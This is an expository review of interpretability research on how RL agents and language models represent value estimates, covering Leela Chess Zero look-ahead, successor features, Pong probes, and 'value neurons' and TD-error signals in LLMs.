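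The map does not influence the agent's behaviour, because the agent still chooses actions by their values, but in the table-based version it is an exact breakdown of those values. In deep Q-learning, a separate network learns the map, so the breakdown is no longer guaranteed to be exact. That network could predict a plausible future that differs from the one implicit in the values. The map also needs an entry for every state, which is manageable for the taxi's 500 states but infeasible for chess.

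Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, take the opposite approach and leave the agent unchanged. They treat its policy as a black box and train a separate estimator to predict a chosen outcome at each future step $h$:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

The outcome $o$ can be a reward or an event, such as running out of fuel. For an event, $O_h$ is the probability that it happens at step $h$. The estimator can also predict what would follow an action the agent did not choose.

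A good estimator learns what will actually happen if the agent follows its policy, which may differ from what the agent's values assume. For the over-cautious blackjack player, it would predict the true risk of going bust. The estimator's output alone is therefore weak evidence of what an agent expects, though comparing it with a belief map recorded in training could expose errors in the agent's expectations.

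### Successor features

Yau and colleagues suggest shrinking their maps by replacing individual states with concepts. A chess agent could then explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight. Successor features are a general way to make such predictions. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Dayan introduced the idea for states in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017.

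The method begins with a list of features $\phi$ whose weighted sum is the reward, $r = \phi^{\top}\mathbf{w}$. As *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) sets out, the successor features are the expected discounted totals of these features, and the same weights turn them into an action value:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

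The vector $\psi$ describes what the agent expects, and $\mathbf{w}$ describes what its designers reward. Leela's three probabilities have the same structure, with a win, a draw and a loss as the features and 1, 0 and −1 as their weights. Changing the draw score changes the middle weight.

This works only if the features make up the reward. Chess gives no reward for pins, so the expected number of pins could not be part of such a sum. It would be a general value function, which *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) describes as a prediction about any signal the agent can observe. Such a prediction could be accurate and still have no bearing on the agent's value.

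Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, applied successor features to 95 matches from Japan's top football league. For attacking players, they used three features:

- the value of a shot, estimated from where the player takes it
- the danger to the player's own team when it loses the ball outside the attacking third without a shot
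- whether the ball is in the attacking third of the pitch, counted at every time step

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. A network then learned the expected undiscounted total of each feature from about 4,600 recorded possessions.

Suppose the network predicts (0.05, 0.02, 12) for one action and (0.15, 0.02, 11) for another. The weighted sums are 2.44 and 2.34, so the first action ranks higher because of its extra time in the attacking third, even though the second has three times the predicted value from shots. If the weight on that time were 0.02, the sums would be 0.28 and 0.36, and the second action would rank higher.

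The published weights make such cases likely. The data have ten time steps per second, so half a second in the attacking third adds $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, as much as a shot that was certain to score. This imbalance is easy to find in the three components but would be hidden in a single value.

Ide and colleagues caution that changing the weights only tests how sensitive the rankings are to them. The network's predictions describe what the recorded players did next. If a team cared less about territory and more about shots, its players would make different decisions later in the move, and all three totals would change. The same problem arises when Leela's users change the draw score without retraining the network.

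The researchers report weak evidence that these football values track good play. Across 20 teams, the correlation between average action value and the quality of chances created over the season was 0.29, too small to distinguish from zero with so few teams. No agent acted on the values, since the players had already made their choices, but in an agent built around successor features, the weighted sum can determine each action. Its features would then show which expected outcomes made one action score higher than another, though not when those outcomes would occur.

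## Whether chess networks represent the moves to come

An ordinary chess network has no output that lists the moves it expects, but its internal layers may still represent them. Suppose White can check with a knight on g6, Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network could give White the same value near 1 either because it represents these three moves or because it has learned that a knight check beside a cornered king, with a rook nearby, usually comes before a win.

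Probes can decode mate threats and queen captures from AlphaZero, and Stockfish's network also detects threats, but many of these are visible on the current board, so they don't establish whether the networks represent future moves. Better evidence for look-ahead would involve a move further in the future, and would show that the network's output depends on the activations that represent that move.

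### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for evidence that Leela Chess Zero's network, used without search, represents future moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers. After each layer, it has 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square receives from every other. The policy head then scores a move from the activations on the squares the piece leaves and lands on.

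This design suggested that the network might also store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. In the example, the activations on h4 would reflect the rook's mating move before either side had played a move.

The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning line, and kept those that met three conditions:

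- A much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, so simple patterns were probably not enough.
- The large network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent, so the researchers knew which line to look for.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so the line was fairly forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47 per cent before filtering. The results therefore apply to difficult tactics, especially sacrifices, and may not hold for quieter positions.

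### Activation patching

Activation patching tests how much an output depends on one part of a network by replacing that part's activations with those from a different input. Jenner and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. They ran the network on a puzzle and recorded the probability $p$ of the correct first move.
2. They made a corrupted version of the position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They chose a change that cut the large network's probability for the correct move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network. Such a change should spoil the winning line without altering the more obvious patterns.
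3. They ran the network on the corrupted position and saved its activations.
4. They ran it on the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations of one square after one layer with the saved ones. The later layers then continued as usual.
5. They recorded how far the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, had fallen. They repeated the test for every square and layer.

In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, since nothing else differed between the two inputs. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move had the largest effect, because the policy head uses it to score that move. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. By comparison, the largest effect from any unrelated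 square in each puzzle averaged 0.55. All these figures come from the policy output.

The opponent's reply did not show a similar effect, even in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. That is surprising if the network works through the line one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Another possibility is that removing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

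### How information about the third move reaches the first

Patching shows that the activations on h4 affect the policy output, but it doesn't show what they represent. They might encode only that a rook can reach a useful square. Jenner and colleagues therefore examined how the network uses the information in these activations, again measuring the effects on the policy output.

Head 12 in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set the weight linking these two squares to zero and left the other 4,095 in the table unchanged, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting all the other weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect. In puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares, however,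 removing the single weight had less effect than removing the others.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When a rook made the third move and the puzzle continued beyond it, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the landing square, except to the square the rook came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The effect therefore depends on which piece will move to the landing square, which is hard to explain if that square holds only general information about the position.

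The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square $t_3$ from that of the first, $t_1$. Apart from a bias term, it gives each square $y$ the probability

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{\exp\big[(U\mathbf{h}_y)^{\top}(V\mathbf{h}_{t_1})\big]}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big[(U\mathbf{h}_{y'})^{\top}(V\mathbf{h}_{t_1})\big]},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The formula copies the way an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

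The probe uses the layers shared by the policy and value outputs, so its accuracy doesn't measure either output. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the network has already selected the third move, because the probe may predict that move from other features. The interventions make this less likely, because they show that the network's own choice depends on the same square.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

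Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching again measured effects on the policy output. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

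The fifth move had a large effect when the opponent had just captured on the landing square of the third move and the player then moved elsewhere, but little effect when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied. The same distinction applied to the third move and, less clearly, to the seventh. Head 12 in layer 12 also showed this distinction at different points in a line, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each future move.

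Cruz interprets this as a general way of processing future moves, but acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A mechanism that responds whenever a sacrifice is followed by a move elsewhere could count as either. Probes also identified the opponent's future moves quite accurately, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

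To study alternative lines, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions where the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each, and where each move had a fairly certain continuation. Only 609 puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

This is good evidence that the network represents parts of both lines, but not that it compares them. The move probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one of two leading moves will usually strengthen the other, even if the network calculates the two lines independently.

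### Correct moves that disappear in the last layers

A network can represent a winning line and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined this in the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). To see which move the network would choose after each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers, kept the rescaling steps between them, and applied the policy head.

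Applying the policy head to earlier layers produced playable policies that improved with depth, even though the head normally receives activations from the last layer. In a tournament, the policy after layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1,082, the one after layer 13 had 1,670, and the full network had 2,268.

The researchers found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct first move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten" puzzles. The full network still gave the player's later moves a probability of more than 50 per cent once the earlier ones had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced it with a quiet move.

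An early layer can also rank the correct move highly just because it is a capture. Early layers often rank captures highly, and 77.9 per cent of the solutions begin with one. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate ranked first after layer 3, long before the layers where the third move's patching effects peak.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct move, and a probe predicted that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the single weight in head 12 displaced the correct move in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, while removing the other 4,095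 weights displaced it in 9.8 per cent. Look-ahead therefore contributes to some of the lost solutions. The 29.9 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the same information can travel through other heads.

The researchers attribute the final choice to a learned preference for safe play. For each layer, they calculated how much moves would change Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats on average, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

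To test whether this preference causes the failures, the researchers changed the activations after layer 13 in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

The edit may do more than uncover solutions that the network had already found, because it also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Most puzzle solutions are forcing moves, so a general push towards attacking play would help with both kinds of puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues found that the effect on threats was larger than its association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict, so a preference for such moves probably explains only part of the result. All these failures and recoveries concern the policy output.

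### Separate pathways for candidate moves

In April 2026, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studied alternatives in another way. The researchers approximated every layer of a larger Leela network, BT4, with sparse features. To find which features influenced a move, they removed one feature at a time and recorded the change in the probability that the network's policy output gave the move. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two leading moves.

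The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) averaged 7.05 per cent, which for two sets of 100 features means about 13 in common. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63 per cent, or about three features. There, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1 per cent on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8 per cent.

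The paper describes this as parallel reasoning. The evidence supports largely separate calculations for different first moves, but those calculations need not include future moves. Part of the separation comes from the network's design, because the policy head scores each move using only the squares where it starts and ends. When both candidate moves started on the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7 per cent.

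The paper's evidence that the network represents future moves comes from individual cases. One is the knight sacrifice and rook mate that Jenner and colleagues also use as their example. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and an attention feature in a late layer carried information about that attack to g6. This supports Jenner and colleagues' result with a different method and a different Leela network, but on the same line of play.

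Another case resembles the forgotten puzzles. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave that move only 28.8 per cent and rated a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed the feature for White's own pawn on g2, the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the original low figure to features that assess White's defences.

### Does the expected result depend on future moves?

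These findings about move choice support only a limited claim about the value output, because the policy and value heads may use the shared layers differently. For example, the policy head could use the rook's mate to rank the knight sacrifice first while the value head makes little use of the mate.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by repeating their interventions and measuring the change in the log odds of a win, taken from the value output. The results were broadly similar. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and intervening on head 12 in layer 12 lowered the log odds by 0.49, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance of winning to 38 per cent. A head in layer 14 also mattered much more to the value than it had to the choice of move. In these solved puzzles, Leela's expected result therefore depends on activations associated with a later move.

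The forgotten puzzles show why that conclusion may not extend to other positions. Sandmann and colleagues recorded the value output before and after the first move of the solution, always from the player's side:

| Puzzles | Win before | Draw before | Loss before | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

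In the forgotten puzzles, the internal layers contain information about a winning line, but the value head gives a loss a higher probability than a win. Someone who decoded the line and concluded that the network expected to win would usually be wrong. After the correct move is played, the same value head rates the position as good.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low values with a version of the Bellman equation:

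$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s \to m)$$

Here $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for move $m$, and $V(s \to m)$ is the value after that move, from the player's side. For the probability of winning, the formula gives an average of 23.0 per cent on the forgotten puzzles, close to the value head's 21.6 per cent. The correct move contributes more than half of the 23.0 per cent, although the policy gives that move an average probability of only 16.9 per cent. The value output therefore seems consistent with a player who usually misses the solution.

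But the value head learned from games in which Leela also used search. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move. If these shares of visits replaced the policy's probabilities, the formula would give a win about 70 per cent of the time. The value head therefore underestimates results from the kind of play it was trained to predict, and appears to share the policy's blind spot.

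Agreement between the two averages can also hide large errors. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 28.7 per cent, and the value head gives a 100 per cent chance of winning after it. The formula therefore predicts a win probability of about 29 per cent before the move, but the value head's output there is 12.3 per cent.

A first test would apply Sandmann and colleagues' edit at layer 13 and record both the chosen move and the value output. If the probability of a win rises with the probability of the solution move, the same preference probably suppresses both. If only the move changes, the network can choose a winning line without predicting the win. Applying the value head after every layer would show whether a high value appears and then disappears, as the correct move does.

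To test whether the value reflects the consequences of a particular future move, researchers could use Leela's probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They would make three slightly different versions of a puzzle, in which the same line led to a draw, a loss or still a win. From each version, they would patch only the activations at the third move's landing square into the original position. If the value depends on where the line leads, the patch from the draw version should mainly raise the probability of a draw, the patch from the loss version should mainly raise that of a loss, and the patch from the win version should change little. If the patches merely removed a favourable pattern, those from the draw and loss versions should have similar effects.

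Researchers could look for the connection in BT4, where one feature in the last layer tends to be active across the chessboard when the predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. The published pathways end at move probabilities, so they do not show what activates these features. Researchers could instead trace the pathways that end at the value output and check whether those pathways include features for later moves, such as the rook attack on h4.

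## Finding value estimates in agents that do not report one

Leela's value head outputs a value estimate directly, but many agents have no such output. A policy network produces only action probabilities, and most language models produce only probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). If such an agent estimates how well it is doing, researchers have to find the estimate in its activations before they can study it.

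The definition of value still applies to an agent that does not report one. When a language model solves a maths problem, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. If a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the value of a state is the probability that the model will go on to reach the correct answer. Researchers can estimate this without looking inside the model by having it complete the same partial solution 100 times. If 60 completions are correct, the value is about 0.6. It is harder to tell whether anything inside the model represents that number.

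### Searching a Pong player for values

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe a search for values in agents that play the video game Pong against each other. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization, the same method used for the Crafter agent. The agent they mainly studied has separate critic and policy networks, so they could try their methods first on the critic, which certainly computes a value, and then on the policy network, which may not.

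Their supervised probes learned to reproduce the critic's value output from the activations of each layer. Their unsupervised probe $f$ used no labels. It adapted contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for features with opposite values on paired inputs. Each pair showed the same moment of a game from one player's side, $s$, and from the other's, $s'$. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a value should satisfy $f(s) = -f(s')$. The probe minimised

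$$L = \big(f(s)+f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1-|f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1-|f(s')|\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term penalises pairs whose outputs do not sum to zero. The second, with weight $\alpha$, pushes the outputs towards 1 or −1, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by outputting 0 for every state.

The unsupervised probe had some success recovering values in the critic's late layers. In the policy network, only the supervised probes recovered values. The unsupervised probe instead detected which side the ball was on or approaching.

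The loss function helps explain this. A feature that equals 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has a loss of zero. A correct value estimate can have a higher loss, because the critic rated most states as even until the ball had passed a paddle, and a pair of states with values of 0 has a loss of $2\alpha$. Minimising the loss therefore favours the ball's position over value, even if the network represents both.

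The supervised result is also weak evidence that the policy network has its own value estimate. The labels came from the critic, so the probes show only that the policy network's activations contain enough information to imitate the critic. Detecting whether the ball had passed the paddle might have been enough for much of that imitation. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and acknowledge that they did not quantitatively compare their probes with either the true discounted rewards or the agent's values.

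*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent whose policy and value heads share only three active neurons. One of them carries almost no information about which action the agent takes, but its correlation with the value output is 0.52. Switching it off lowers the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. The paper concludes that this neuron mainly supports value estimation. But the value head doesn't choose actions during play, so the lower score must come from the neuron's effect on the policy head. Another of the three neurons has nearly the same correlation with the value output, 0.51.

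### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in language models. They published the paper in February and revised it in November. In their usage, a neuron is one entry in the list of activations that each layer passes to the next. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers each question once, and the researchers record the reward, such as whether the answer is correct.
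2. They train a probe, here a small two-layer network, to estimate the value from one layer's activations.
3. They rank the neurons by the total absolute weight that each one has in the probe.
4. They discard the lowest-ranked neurons, up to 99 per cent of them, and measure how well the rest predict success.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The main tests used activations from the end of the question, before the model wrote anything.

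The AUC stayed largely stable as the researchers discarded neurons, both across Qwen, Llama and Phi models and across questions on maths, science, coding and instruction following. On a set of maths problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of a completed answer, where the activations can reflect all the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues call the highest-ranked neurons value neurons and conclude that the information is concentrated in them. A stable AUC shows that a few neurons are enough for prediction, but it doesn't show that the others lack the information. If a thousand neurons carried the same signal, ten of them might predict almost as well as all thousand.

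The probes select similar neurons in related models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and a version of it that had further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The top 1 per cent of neurons in the two models overlapped by about 44 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Much of what the probe uses was therefore present before the further training.

### Difficulty, length and the current attempt

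Before the model starts writing, a value estimate should measure how difficult the task is for that model, because the value of that state is the model's chance of answering correctly. Task difficulty is therefore not a confounder at this stage, but cues such as the question's length or topic are, because they may predict difficulty even if the model has not assessed its own chances.

Xu and colleagues tested several predictors of success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of short maths problems. They had trained the value probe on a different set.

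| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.692 |
| Length of the question | 0.661 |
| Linear direction that uses all neurons | 0.641 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.640 |
| Probability of the first token of the answer | 0.570 |

The value neurons did best, but they ranked only about three more pairs per hundred correctly than question length did, so length could explain much of the probe's success.

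Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the part of each activation that length predicts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) includes this step when testing whether a probe can predict if a model's code will pass. Its probe reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. This step removes only the linear effect of length, so any non-linear effect remains, as do differences in topic.

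Comparing two attempts at the same question removes all of these differences. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the interval around the 0.243 gap is wide, from 0.129 to 0.365. Across questions, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted success about as well as the activations. Between two answers to the same question, the activations still carried a signal that question length and topic cannot explain.

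### Dopamine neurons

A value estimate should change as the work goes well or badly. The standard measure of such a change is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Xu and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99999, so discounting hardly matters. If a reasoning step raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, the TD error is about +0.4. If the estimate is 0.9 just before the final answer, the error is +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in the brain signal a similar difference between received and expected reward, so Xu and colleagues call the artificial neurons that track TD errors "dopamine neurons".

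To find neurons that track TD errors, the researchers rescaled each neuron's activations within a response, averaged them over each paragraph and trained a second probe to predict the errors. They selected the top 50 neurons in each layer, including neuron 1517 in layer 5. In one solution, this neuron's activation peaked when the model reached a key conclusion around the 300th token, and again near the final answer. In another, it dropped when the model made a mistake between the 400th and 600th tokens.

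A neuron that responds whenever the model states a result could also produce the two peaks, though it would not explain the drop. Plotting only the best-matching neurons also makes a good match more likely. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of supposed parallels between language models and brains, traced one such finding, a neural code for magnitude, to selection bias. Neuron 1517 passed one check against this bias by ranking in the top 50 again on a second set of maths problems.

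Averaged over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation with the TD errors was only 0.281. That figure uses only steps with errors larger than 0.3 in magnitude, and the other cut-offs tested gave between 0.152 and 0.267. The dopamine probe still helped choose among reasoning steps during a search, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for an existing method of scoring steps. But an outside program chose the steps, so the gain does not show that the model itself uses the signal.

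*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) had already reported TD signals in Llama 3 70B. In that study, the model solved reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its prompt rather than reasoning through a maths question.

### Switching off value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo depends on its value neurons by setting those in layer 2 to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed other components that earlier studies had identified as unusually large or influential. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems and one of science questions.

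| Components set to zero | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Attention sink | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Super weights | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Massive activations | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |

The value neurons clearly do something important, but a loss of accuracy is a poor test of whether they encode an estimate of success. Deleting a separate critic from a trained Pong agent would not change any of its moves. If a language model used its estimate to decide when to check its work, losing that estimate might reduce accuracy somewhat, but a halved MATH500 score suggests broader damage. Layer 2 is near the start of the network, so a fault there can disrupt every later computation.

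The same problem affects another of the paper's tests. Switching off the 20% of neurons ranked highest for value moved the peaks and troughs of neuron 1517, while switching off a random 20% had little effect. A disrupted value estimate could explain the difference, but so could damage to the model's general processing.

Xu and colleagues name large activation magnitudes and the probe's stability across repeated answers as confounders that their interventions do not rule out. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

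### Steering confidence up and down

A more specific test would shift the estimate in either direction and look for changes in behaviour that depends on expected success. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with questions a model may decline to answer. The researchers built directions for high and low confidence, steered the model with each, and compared how often it abstained with an unsteered baseline. But they defined confidence as the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. A direction built this way may partly represent the choice to abstain, in which case an effect on abstention would be unsurprising.

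Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a wider range of behaviour. They wrote 300 artificial conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they averaged Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule. The value axis is the direction given by subtracting the "before" average from the "after" average.

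On rules not used to build it, the axis separated the tokens before that point from those after it with an AUC above 0.95. The second group always comes later in the paragraph, however, so a direction that tracked position could also score well. The results on other tasks are more informative. Steering the model towards high value made it more likely to say that a partial solution to a competition maths problem would succeed. When asked instead whether the solution would fail, the steered model was less likely to say yes, so the steering did not simply favour that word. Steering towards high value also reduced backtracking and led to shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

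These results show that the axis influences how confidently the model proceeds, but the axis may not measure the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by comparing correct programs with altered versions of the same programs. Replacing the variable names with single letters, which does not change what a program does, lowered the values more clearly than introducing real bugs did.

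One possible explanation is that the axis tracks how closely a text resembles what the model would normally write. This could also explain why training a model to prefer a word raised the value of that word, and why fine-tuning on a benchmark raised the value of its reference answers. It fits less well with the results on the last ten tokens before the model judged its own answer. The text there was largely the same question each time, yet the axis still separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to which the model assigns equal probability would help distinguish the two explanations.

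The axis also seems to have little influence on which option the model chooses. Raising the value of one item in a user's list did not make the model choose it more often. AlphaZero's value output, by contrast, directly affects which moves its search selects.

### Checking a decoded value against results

In chess, the training loss fixes what the value output means, the search uses it, and game results show how accurate it is. With a decoded value, researchers have to establish all three themselves. The AUC helps only with accuracy, and even a perfect estimate can have a low AUC. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the questions and a 50 per cent chance on the rest. An estimate that gave exactly these probabilities would have an AUC of 0.74, because the outcome of any single attempt is partly luck. The 0.692 for value neurons could therefore come from a good estimate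 on questions of similar difficulty or a mediocre one on questions that vary widely in difficulty.

Repeated sampling would give a better standard. Researchers could stop a solution at several points, generate 100 completions from each, and compare the share of correct answers with the decoded value. A similar check would work for Leela's draw probabilities. Researchers could also test whether a model's activations predict its own success better than they predict another model's. If the activations predict both equally well, the probe is probably measuring general problem difficulty.

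Games can provide exact values for language models too. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to move through a maze using text. Some tiles gave a reward, some a penalty, and the rest a very small penalty. They found an internal direction that they call a functional welfare axis. Williams argues that such directions influence behaviour, but that the evidence does not determine what role they play, such as whether they reflect pleasant and unpleasant states or only preferences and value judgments.

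A maze would allow a precise test of whether a decoded estimate tracks expected reward. If an agent were certain to take a route across five ordinary tiles, each subtracting 0.01, to a reward of 1, its undiscounted value would be 0.95. Researchers could lengthen the route or place a penalty tile on it, recalculate the value from the agent's own action probabilities, and check whether the decoded estimate changed by the same amount.
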